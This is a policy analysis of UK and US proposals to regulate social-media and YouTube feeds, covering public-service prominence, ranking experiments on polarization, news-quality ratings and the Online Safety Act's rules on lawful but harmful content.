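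YouTube told MPs in March 2026 that the BBC had a "supply problem" because it had too few children's programmes to fill the shelves YouTube had offered it, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the hearing, *Committee oral evidence* (2026). Beyond the Vote also reports that broadcasters told the same committee in April that YouTube pays too little to fund new children's programmes and doesn't give them prominence. Both complaints could be true. Better placement would bring more viewers to a shrinking stock of programmes, but would not fund many new ones unless YouTube also paid more per view.

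### Who counts, and whose videos drop

The UK's list of six public-service broadcasters hasn't changed since 1997, eight years before YouTube existed. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) sets out three ways to change it, by designating institutions, services or individual pieces of content. The choice would determine how a clip from a BBC soap is treated compared with a carefully researched documentary from an independent history channel.

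| What qualifies | BBC soap clip | Independent history documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Yes | Only if the channel's owner wins designation |
| Services | Yes, if the BBC's YouTube channel wins designation | Yes, if the history channel wins designation |
| Content | Only if the clip meets the definition | Yes, if the video meets the definition |

Designating institutions is the simplest option and the closest to current law, but it would promote a designated institution's soap over an independent creator's documentary. Designating content fits the aim best, but no regulator could check 20 million uploads a day. Creators would have to apply, which would favour those with staff to fill in the forms.

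For news, DCMS suggests starting from the Online Safety Act's definition of a recognised news publisher, which covers broadcasters and UK-based publishers that have editorial control, a standards code and a way of handling complaints, and whose material is created by more than one person. The definition depends on how a publisher is organised and not on whether its stories are accurate, so it would exclude a careful journalist who works alone on YouTube but include a fiercely partisan newspaper. DCMS is considering extra conditions, such as stricter standards on the use of AI.

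Suppose YouTube had to reserve 3 of the 20 places on a home screen for public-service videos. A viewer who often watches the BBC on YouTube might see little change, but one who never does would lose three of their usual recommendations. The rule would therefore displace the most videos for the people it is meant to reach.

British creators would lose less on average than they fear. Streaming Media's *YouTube praises UK creativity; pushes back on “forced prominence”* (2026) reports that Pedro Pina, YouTube's head of Europe and the Middle East, said in August that over 80% of the viewing of British content on YouTube happens abroad. If views fell in proportion to the places lost, a typical British channel would lose 15% of its home views, or about 3% of its total. A channel on British politics with 90% of its audience at home would lose 13.5%. Such a channel competes most directly with BBC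 News and may well criticise the government that wrote the rule.

### The objections and the replies

David Wheeldon, who runs YouTube's public policy in Europe, wrote in *The future of discovery* (2026) that viewers should decide what succeeds, and that independent creators lose when governments pick winners. Ferri (2026) reported in *La BBC vuole una corsia preferenziale su YouTube. I creator britannici insorgono* that British YouTubers told the government not to manipulate the algorithms, and that they fear losing ground after building their own audiences and businesses. An anonymous *Consultation response* to Ofcom objects to replacing a "meritocratic" algorithm with a state list.

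However, viewers don't decide alone what they watch, because YouTube chooses what its software predicts and how much each prediction counts, just as X does. The Freelance's *Defend public service broadcasters* (2026), from a branch of the National Union of Journalists, makes this argument and a stronger one about the end of aerial broadcasting, which the government wants in 2034 or 2044. The guide positions that broadcasters get in return for their duties would then matter far less, and a foreign company's software would decide much of what British people see.

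Broadcasters also argue that they pay for things most creators don't, such as impartial newsrooms and drama made outside London. Carolyn McCall, ITV's chief executive, told Press Gazette that public-service broadcasters underpin the wider creative economy. One broadcaster contrasted broadcasters' work with that of "a creator in your bedroom", which Tubefilter (2025), a trade site for online video, called out of date because some creators now employ dozens of people. The argument about costs is better, and it supports helping broadcasters. But it leaves open whether creators should lose reach as a result, since the government could pay for programmes directly.

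Ravindran's *YouTube Says Somebody Has to Lose. Britain Is Fighting Back* reports that Pina called visibility on YouTube a "zero-sum game". DCMS rejected this. Pina is right about the home screen, where a place given to one video is lost to another. DCMS may be right about the industry as a whole if broadcasters spend the extra income on British producers and creators, but it gives no estimate of that spending.

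### The American rule for cable

The closest American precedent is the 1992 law that requires cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. Larger systems had to set aside up to a third of their channels. Congress wanted to preserve free television for the roughly 40% of homes without cable. Cable companies and programmers sued, and in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) the Supreme Court treated the rule as content-neutral, because stations qualified by broadcasting over the air, regardless of what they showed. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and it upheld the law by 5 to 4 in 1997.

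Evidence that the burden was small helped the government. Cable companies had met 87% of their obligations with unused channels, and 94.5% of the 11,628 systems had not dropped any programming. A home screen has no unused places, but a video that loses its place there can still be found by searching YouTube, whereas a cable channel that lost its slot disappeared from that system.

*Turner* also relied on the cable company's physical control of the line into the home. YouTube has no such control, because a viewer can open iPlayer on the same phone. The biggest difference is in who qualifies, because if Congress chose stations for their trustworthiness or impartiality, a court would have to look at what they broadcast, and the law would probably face strict scrutiny. Congress could avoid this by favouring every licensed station regardless of content. But a station that lost its licence would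 then also lose its place in the feed, which would give the FCC even more power over stations it dislikes.

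## What experiments show about changing the ranking

Lawmakers who want feeds to favour quality assume that a different ranking would change what people see and make them better informed, less hostile or more satisfied. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on real users. They once needed a platform's cooperation to do this, but browser extensions now let them reorder a volunteer's feed as it loads, and Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds.

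Many of the trials measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Participants usually rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers also report results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small.

### What engagement ranking selects

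*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two lists of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users. One list had the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown first, and the other had the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order.

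The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Users wanted these tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted the political ones less (0.18). The complaint behind HF 4400, that engagement is a poor guide to what people want, therefore looks right for political tweets but weak for the feed as a whole.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about twenty per user, by whether the user wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry and partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It showed fewer attacks on the user's own party but about as many on the other party. A law that made platforms follow expressed preferences could easily have the same effect on political posts.

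Breaking ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility fixed most of this in the simulation. The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so a real platform might find more civil posts from the other side. An American legislature that required this kind of tie-breaking would be regulating speech by its content, since somebody has to decide which tweets are hostile.

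Other teams have found similar selection elsewhere. Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* summarises a trial led by William Brady, who ran an engagement-ranked feed he had built on Bluesky around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

On X in 2023, posts by news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Political activists' share was 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one. The chronological feed contains only accounts the user follows, so X was showing people less news than they had chosen to see. This is useful evidence for British ministers who want news to be more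 prominent.

### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Those users engaged less and saw different political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related trials on Facebook, which removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes. The results, published in 2023, seemed to suggest that ranking mattered less than people feared.

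Researchers have since questioned that interpretation. Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) showed that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group, which was using the algorithmic feed. The trial therefore can't establish how much misinformation Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people.

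Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

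The people whose views moved had all chosen the chronological feed beforehand, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. If the explanation is right, a law that offered a chronological feed to people already on X would change their politics little, though it might have more effect on people with new accounts. If legislators cite the conservative shift as their reason for acting, a court could take that as evidence that they wanted to suppress a viewpoint.

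All these trials changed the feeds of a few people and left everyone else's alone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving everyone a chronological feed. In the simulation, engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, and the debate became less segregated, an effect that individual surveys would miss. These are a model's predictions, and engagement rose in a third of the runs, but they are a reason not to treat the trials' null results as final.

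### Reranking by hostility

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues directly changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X. They recruited 1,256 users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which picked out political posts and counted how many of eight themes each expressed, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with four or more themes far down the feed, and in the other, it added more of them.

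After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did, on a 100-degree scale. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The first group's exposure had fallen by 91%, so the 2.1-degree shift came from removing nearly all of this material, which made up about a tenth of the feed. The margin of error for that shift runs from almost zero to four degrees.

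The eight themes also include "support for undemocratic candidates" and "biased evaluation of politicized facts". If a state required companies to demote posts on those grounds, officials would have to decide which candidates are undemocratic, and it is hard to imagine an American court allowing that. Article 10 would be a serious obstacle in Britain too.

### Five rankings over six months

The longest trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking.

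Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the gap between the parties. The effect is so small that, if answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person would be less polarized than a randomly chosen untreated person about 50.8% of the time. The result is only just distinguishable from chance, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, which makes a fluke more likely. But Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect, which makes that less likely.

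Two of the rankings had significant effects individually. One raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lowered posts with insults or outrage. A version that only raised the first kind of post had no significant effect, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

The other was Add News, which filled up to 15% of the feed with stories from 95 outlets that experts rated highly. It reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, but it did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the news, and they reported a worse experience on the platforms. Add News resembles the rule the British government is considering for trustworthy news, so ministers shouldn't assume that prominence alone will make people better informed.

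The feed improved according to experts' ratings, but users reported that it got worse. Under Minnesota's SF 4380, which measures long-term value through users' answers, a platform with this result would have had a reason to remove the news again.

A third ranking, Diverse Approval, resembled HF 4400's idea of favouring posts that varied users rate highly. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The estimated effect was a reduction in polarization, but it was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against agreement-based ranking, because the experiment used the model's predictions instead of real users' ratings.

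### Turning down the loudest accounts

Brady's Bluesky trial included a feed that might be easier to defend in court. It reduced the reach of extreme users whom engagement ranking tends to over-represent, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). For eight weeks, about 2,000 people used either this feed, an engagement-ranked one or a chronological one. The new feed contained less outrage than the engagement-ranked one, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more. It did not significantly reduce hostility between the parties, according to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

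Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team made no "top-down decision about content itself". If that is right, a legislature could present a similar rule as content-neutral. But Fabio Giglietto's website lists toxicity reduction and the promotion of constructive dialogue among the new feed's filters, and software can't pick out politically extreme users without looking at their politics, so a court would probably see such a rule as content-based. A limit on how often any one account can appear would be legally safer, and X already applies a version of it by cutting the scores of an author's repeat posts. None of the trials in this section tested that limit alone.

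### The cost in time spent

Platforms' main commercial objection is that users would spend less time on better feeds. Stray and colleagues found only small changes, with their rankings cutting Facebook use by about 22 seconds a day and Reddit use by 12, and increasing X use by 19. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. After *Science* published the later version, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain interpreted the results as showing that hostile posts are linked to greater engagement, which would give platforms a strong incentive to keep them.

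Chronological feeds seem to reduce engagement more than modest reranking does. Engagement fell in the Meta trial and was 0.14 standard deviations higher among the X users who switched to the algorithmic feed. A legislature worried about the burden on platforms would do better to ask for a modest reranking than for a chronological default.

### Whether quality ratings agree

A law that favours good sources needs someone to rate them. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites. Correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers concluded that experts broadly agree on which sites are better.

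They agree much less on where to draw the line. The table gives scores from three of the six, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

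NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, treats a score below 0.60 as a failure to meet basic standards. With that cut-off, USA Today passes under all three raters and Breitbart fails under all three. Fox News passes only with Ad Fontes, and the Chicago Tribune fails only with the fact-checkers. The raters also put partisan sites in different orders. The fact-checkers score Fox News far above the left-wing Common Dreams, while Media Bias/Fact Check scores Fox News lower than Common Dreams.

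Ratings like these are good enough to push the worst sites down a feed, but they are a poor basis for a statutory list of approved publishers, because the choice of rater would decide whether some of America's best-known outlets made the list. Lin and colleagues also point out that giving each site one score means treating all its articles as equally good.

Crowds and language models would be cheaper than experts, but their disagreements with experts have a political pattern. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, a 2020 study, found that two groups of ordinary raters matched experts more closely on articles from left-leaning publications. The experts, some from science and some from journalism, also disagreed with one another.

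Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, asked three language models to judge 2,302 news sites from their homepages. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and wrongly marked right-leaning sites as unreliable more often than others. GPT-4o mini did worst on reliable sites, marking 33% of them as unreliable. If 90 of every 100 sites in a feed were reliable, it would reject about 30 of them. Even if it also caught all ten unreliable sites, about three quarters of the sites it rejected would be reliable.

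All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so those error rates are probably out of date. A regulator would still need to check whether current models have the same political lean. A rule that mistakenly demoted reliable conservative sites more often than reliable liberal ones would be hard to defend in court, however accurate it was overall.

### Who took part, and for how long

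People who agree to install a researcher's browser extension are unusual. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that over 250,000 people started the screening survey. The final sample was 9,386, less than 4% of that number, and about 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. This probably made the measured effects smaller, because participants still saw the ordinary feed there.

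The trials were short compared with the time a law stays in force. Milli and colleagues took snapshots of a feed, and Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for seven days. Even the six-month trial lasted only half as long as the holdout test in SF 4380.

These experiments also left out the people who write the posts. If every feed rewarded constructive posts, politicians and influencers might write more of them, which Stray and colleagues expect would strengthen the effect. But creators might instead learn to use phrases that the software misclassifies as compassionate, which could weaken it. A trial that changes a few thousand feeds can't show which would happen, because creators have no reason to write differently for so few readers.

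### Which legislative claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that engagement ranking shows people angrier and more divisive posts than a chronological feed would, though the evidence comes from Twitter in 2023 and Bluesky in 2024. The trials also support the claim that better ranking modestly reduces hostility. A legislator could fairly promise a small improvement in how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other, with little reduction in the time people spend on the platform.

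The evidence weighs against promising that a chronological option will change existing users' views, and there is no good evidence yet that promoting reliable news makes people better informed. Stray and colleagues also found no effect on well-being or support for partisan violence.

Some claims behind the bills remain untested. None of these trials ranked live feeds by ratings from a varied set of users, as HF 4400 would have required, or maximized a long-term value metric for a year. All were American and none included YouTube or TikTok, so British ministers would have to extrapolate from them. The gap between evidence and legislation is widest for children. Minnesota and Illinois passed rules for minors after dropping the general quality standard, but Milli and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues, and Stray and colleagues recruited only adults.

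## Lawful but harmful content in the Online Safety Act

The laws and proposals described so far would mostly promote good posts. Britain's Online Safety Act instead makes companies hold back bad posts, including some that are legal. People have argued about restricting legal posts since before Parliament passed the Act.

### Illegal, harmful or just bad

Lawful but harmful content is legal to publish, but a regulator wants companies to restrict or demote it because of its effects. Under the Act, illegal content must amount to a criminal offence. In written evidence to MPs, Ofcom (2025) counted more than 130 priority offences, including terrorism, threats and fraud. Low-quality content may be false or tedious without posing the kind of danger the Act addresses.

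| Post | Legal? | Duty towards adults | Duty towards children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death threat | No | Take it down | Take it down |
| Tips on hiding an eating disorder | Usually | Optional filters, on the largest services | Keep it from them entirely |
| A video promoting a dangerous stunt | Usually | None beyond the company's own rules | Keep it out of their feeds |
| A false vaccine rumour from someone who believes it | Yes | None beyond the company's own rules | None beyond the company's own rules |
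| Clickbait | Yes | None beyond the company's own rules | None beyond the company's own rules |

Harm is harder to judge than illegality because it depends on the reader. A post about counting calories may help one person and hurt another who has anorexia.

### How "legal but harmful" came and went

In April 2019 the government's *Online Harms White Paper* proposed a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation on companies to take reasonable steps to keep their users safe, with a regulator to enforce it. The harms it listed ranged from terrorism to trolling and disinformation, much of which is legal.

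Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary at the time, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at Essex, and her collaborator Will Perrin had persuaded him to take this approach. Wright thought the alternative, a list of dos and don'ts, would go out of date almost as soon as officials finished writing it.

The draft bill of May 2021 turned the idea into duties to protect adults as well as children. The largest platforms would have had to state in their terms of service how they dealt with legal content harmful to adults, and to follow those terms. The draft defined such content by its likely effect on "an adult of ordinary sensibilities", and ministers would have named priority types in regulations.

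The draft would have let companies leave all of this content up, provided that they said so. Critics expected companies to remove it anyway, since few would want to announce that they welcomed material on an official list of harms. In July 2021 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee rejected the adult duties on free-speech grounds, arguing that Parliament should make seriously harmful content a crime. Peers debated the committee's report in October 2022 (Parallel Parliament, *Freedom of Expression (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2022).

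The bill became an issue in the 2022 Conservative leadership contest, in which Kemi Badenoch called it "legislating for hurt feelings". That November, Michelle Donelan, the new culture secretary, announced that she would remove the bill's duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults.

Two other duties replaced them, both limited to Category 1 services, the largest platforms on Ofcom's register. First, these platforms may take down posts or ban users only as their own terms of service allow, and must enforce those terms consistently. Second, they must offer adults optional tools for seeing less of certain legal content, such as posts that promote self-harm or abuse people for their race or religion.

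The Act therefore kept the official list of harmful material, but each user now decides whether to apply it. This is much easier to defend under Article 10, because adults who want to read such posts still can. It also protects fewer people, because most users never use the controls.

The Act's provisions for adults are also behind schedule. According to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026), Ofcom designated the first Category 1 services on 10 July 2026. Its consultation on user choice and control closed on 2 October, according to the law firm tracker Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Platforms are still waiting for the final rules four years after Donelan's announcement.

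### What the codes ask of children's feeds

Donelan kept the duties covering legal content that is harmful to children. The Act sorts this content into three groups. Primary priority content is pornography and material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Priority content includes bullying, hateful abuse, violence and dangerous stunts. The third group is any other content that poses "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of UK children".

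Services must not make primary priority content available to under-18s at all, and must not push the other harmful content to them in their feeds (Ofcom, 2026). Personalised feeds are the main way children come across harmful content, according to Ofcom research that LBC reported in May 2026.

For a service with a recommender system, Ofcom's code works roughly as follows.

1. The company assesses how likely children are to meet each kind of harmful content on its service, and how its algorithms affect that. The feed measures apply where the risk is medium or high.
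2. It works out which users are children. Ofcom's *Online age checks must be in force from tomorrow* required highly effective age checks from 25 July 2025 on sites that allow the most harmful material, including sites that carry no pornography. A company that skips the check has to treat everyone as a child.
3. It estimates which posts are likely to be harmful, using its moderation labels, its software and users' reports.
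4. It filters the worst of these posts out of children's feeds and keeps the others from gaining prominence there. On a system like X's, a company could drop posts before scoring them or cut their scores afterwards.
5. Riskier services also let children say that they don't want to see a recommended post, and adjust the feed.

The third step changed most between the draft and the final code. In April 2025 a senior Ofcom official said platforms must take a more "precautionary" approach and go beyond content already flagged as harmful (Figueiredo, 2025, *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*). Platforms therefore act on the probability that a post is harmful, and lawful, harmless posts get caught.

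Suppose a service has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 promote eating disorders. Its software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would remove 950 harmful posts and 1,980 harmless ones from children's feeds, so about two thirds of the removed posts would be harmless.

The errors wouldn't fall on harmless posts at random. If they did, a child would hardly notice losing 2% of them. Software looking for posts that promote eating disorders will tend to confuse them with posts about recovery. If 2,000 of the harmless posts are about recovery and half the mistakes fall on them, children lose almost half of the recovery posts, which may be the ones a child with an eating disorder most needs.

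In October 2026, in its first statutory review of content harmful to children, Ofcom recommended making depression content and body stigma content priority categories. A post that romanticises despair and a post in which a teenager describes being depressed can use nearly the same words, so platforms would probably misclassify depression content more often than pornography.

### Suspected illegal posts

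In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a package called Additional Safety Measures. DIGIT reported that, under one part of it, platforms would stop recommending posts that might be illegal until a moderator had reviewed them. Ofcom had in mind the riots after the Southport murders and livestreamed terrorist attacks, where a post can reach a large audience before anyone checks it.

The proposal survived, but apparently only for children. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the online safety minister's statement to Parliament on 16 November, describes a measure to protect child users from suspected illegal content in recommender feeds while companies assess it, but includes no such measure for adults' feeds.

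The government laid four amended codes and a new one before Parliament that day (DCMS, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice*, 2026). Either House has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so the feed measure cannot apply before mid-January 2027.

The new code concerns software that looks for child sexual abuse images nobody has identified before. Platforms already use hash matching, which compares an upload with a database of known illegal images and rarely makes mistakes. Recognising a new image requires judgment, but what counts as one is fairly clear. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such software for a wider range of harms. That would pose a much greater risk to free speech, because whether a message is a threat or a false communication depends on context that software often lacks.

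Ofcom dealt with emergencies separately in its *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published in June, and the resulting amendments took effect on 2 November. Services in scope need a written internal plan for crises, which Reed Smith summarises as serious threats to public safety linked to a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content. Services do not have to publish the plan, so users may not learn what a company has decided to restrict during a riot.

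### Falsehoods that break no law

These measures would not have covered most of the rumours that spread after Southport. Ofcom told MPs that the Act does not name misinformation as a harm that services must address. It applies to false claims only when they are also illegal. The relevant offences include foreign interference, which covers disinformation from hostile states, and sending a message the sender knows to be false with intent to cause harm. Someone who repeats a false rumour in good faith commits neither offence.

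Platforms' own terms can cover some lawful but harmful content. If a Category 1 service bans health misinformation, it will have to enforce the ban consistently, but it can avoid this duty by removing the ban from its terms.

In its July 2025 report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the Act would have made little difference to the 2024 unrest even if it had been fully in force. The committee proposed requiring platforms to assess and report on the risks from legal but harmful content, including misinformation that their algorithms amplify. Platforms would also have to identify and demote potentially significantly harmful posts that fact-checkers had found misleading or that cited unreliable sources. Users would have a right to reset the data used to recommend content to them.

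The committee's proposal would have brought back part of what Donelan removed, but in a narrower form. The 2021 draft asked companies to write a policy on harmful content, while the committee specified demotion rather than removal. Facebook's emergency changes after the 2020 US election reduced the misinformation people saw, which is some evidence that demotion works.

The weak point is the category of "unreliable sources", because expert raters disagree about which sources belong in it, as they did over the Chicago Tribune. A duty limited to specific claims that fact-checkers had examined would be easier to justify, though a rumour can cause harm before fact-checkers examine it.

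The government replied that autumn, agreeing with much of the committee's diagnosis but not adopting the new duties. It relied instead on the Act's existing coverage of illegal content and content harmful to children. Under current law, a platform may therefore amplify dangerous mistakes made in good faith as much as it likes in British adults' feeds.

### The free-speech case

Critics argue that the Online Safety Act will lead companies to restrict a good deal of speech that Parliament meant to leave alone. They say the Act's categories are too vague to apply with confidence, yet Parliament has left companies to apply them and requires companies to act before any court has ruled. Critics also point out that companies face penalties for restricting too little and almost none for restricting too much.

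Graham Smith, a lawyer who has written about the Act since its White Paper, criticises it as vague. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, starts from the principle that people must be able to foresee what the law requires of them. He points out that this protects users as well as companies, because a company that restricts a post to meet its duties affects the author's rights under Article 10. An author who can't predict which posts a platform will restrict will avoid some lawful subjects.

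The premise is strongest against the Act's residual category for children, because nobody can say in advance how many children are "an appreciable number". It is weaker against the named categories, because Ofcom publishes long guidance on each. Smith's own standard also favours detailed rules. When the Children's Commissioner complained that the children's code read like a technical document for companies, Smith replied that it was meant to be one.

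The best evidence on over-restriction comes from the week after the children's duties took effect. BBC's *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks* found that X had restricted these posts for users who had not proved their age:

- a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family's bodies, which showed no bodies
- footage of a drone destroyed in mid-air over Ukraine, with nobody hurt
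- a speech in Parliament by Katie Lam, a Conservative MP, describing the rape of a child by a grooming gang
- Goya's painting *Saturn Devouring His Son*

The speech was freely available on Parliament's website. Reddit put age checks on a 48,000-member forum about the war in Ukraine. It did the same to r/IsraelCrimes, whose moderators blamed the state, according to 404 Media's *UK Users Need to Post Selfie or Photo ID*. In Byline Times' *Age-Gated* (2025), campaigners said the checks were censoring activism.

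These companies did not delete the posts, and adults could see them after an age check. This still burdens adults, particularly those who browse without an account. Up to 37% of X's users and 59% of Reddit's browse this way, and they get the version meant for children.

The Act accounts for some of the restrictions, because its definition of violent content for children includes graphic depictions of serious violence. Real war footage may well meet that definition, but a video with no bodies in it does not. X restricted such a video and lifted the restriction after the BBC asked about it, which suggests that X relied on a crude filter rather than a considered reading of the law.

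The BBC could not tell how many posts were affected, but it found that the checks had significantly reduced violent and pornographic material on unverified accounts. Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's digital rights at the London School of Economics, thought companies might improve with practice. She also thought they might be over-blocking to undermine the Act, whose critics include X's owner, Elon Musk. If so, the law is still partly responsible, since it gave X an easy excuse.

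Platforms appear to make many mistakes when they restrict posts. Irandoost and Parry, in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, cite European Commission figures showing that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally over two years. People tend to appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate for all decisions is probably lower. The figures also concern the EU's own law, which requires companies to report such reversals, rather than the Online Safety Act.

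Prior restraint means blocking speech before anyone has ruled that it is unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights does not forbid it, but said in the *Spycatcher* newspaper case of 1991 that it needs the most careful scrutiny, because even a short delay can deprive news of its value. The measure on suspected illegal posts partly fits this definition. The post stays on its author's page, but a feed that filters out old posts, as X's does, may never show it, even after a moderator clears it.

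Limiting the measure to children removes most of this objection, but not all of it, because adults who haven't passed an age check may get a child's feed. The objection would apply in full if Ofcom later extended the measure to everyone.

Supporters of the Act want companies to look harder for illegal posts. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, told the Lords in November 2026 that the Act already obliges platforms to search for illegal content instead of waiting for complaints. He said that Ofcom denied this in its written evidence. Ofcom's caution has some merit on free-speech grounds, because a duty to search everything for over 130 offences would produce many more errors.

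Finally, the Act leaves companies to judge whether a post is illegal. A court that tries someone for a false communication hears evidence about what the defendant knew, but a moderator usually has only the post. Under section 192, the company must treat the post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of the offence is present, including the state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told the BBC that these decisions need well-staffed teams, and that X and Meta have cut theirs.

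### The replies

Woods answers that companies already make such judgments. She told the Lords committee that a service's design is not neutral about content and that companies control that design, so it is legitimate to make them responsible for it. This is a good reply to the claim that feeds would be free of judgment without the Act, but it does not fully answer the critics. Article 10 limits the state, so X demoting a post for fear of a fine is legally different from X demoting it for its own reasons.

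Woods also thinks Ofcom has implemented her idea too narrowly. Its codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, which she attributes to the Act explicitly mentioning both. These measures are also the most likely to restrict lawful posts, so supporters and critics of the Act may agree more than they admit about the problems with Ofcom's codes.

As the bill went through the Lords, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded the children's charity 5Rights Foundation, pressed for it to cover harm that features and algorithms cause to children, whatever the content. A company that turns off autoplay for children doesn't have to decide whether a war video is too graphic. But design rules alone would not keep a pro-anorexia post from a child who follows its author, so the Act would still need some content duties.

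Ofcom replies that the Act regulates systems and does not make it responsible for removing individual posts. Wright has criticised the regulator from the other side, telling the Commons in February 2025 that it wrongly demands substantial evidence before calling a measure proportionate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025). Ofcom can answer that it must respect human rights law. A measure that restricts lawful speech needs evidence that it works, and Wright's looser standard would make Ofcom's codes easier to challenge in court.

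### What section 22 requires

Section 22 is the Act's main safeguard for speech. Whenever a company chooses or applies a safety measure, it must have "particular regard" to protecting users' freedom of expression within the law. Ofcom has warned that it could fine companies that don't.

For the Gaza video, this would mean that X should consider how much lawful reporting its filter would catch before switching it on. X could test the filter on a sample of war coverage. If the filter kept catching clips without graphic images, X could send news footage to human reviewers or narrow what the filter looks for. Users who think X has wrongly restricted their posts or misjudged their age can complain under section 21, and X should use those complaints to find its errors.

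The Act requires Category 1 services to assess how their safety measures affect expression and privacy, including how they treat journalism. They must publish the assessment and state what they have done in response. They also have duties to protect journalism and content of democratic importance, which would plainly include an MP's speech. None of these duties applied when X restricted Lam's speech, because Ofcom had not yet designated any Category 1 services.

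The general duty is weak because it governs only how a company makes decisions. A company that considered the effect on war reporting, wrote down its reasons and kept the filter might well comply. A company that follows the safeguards in Ofcom's codes also counts as having met the duty. Woodhouse notes that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints, so users get little help from it with particular posts.

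Enforcement so far also gives companies little reason to worry about restricting too much. The investigations and fines that Reed Smith lists for September and October 2026 concern matters such as missing age checks, unanswered requests for information and intimate images. None concerns a company that restricted too much, and lawyers will take this into account when they advise companies on how strictly to filter.

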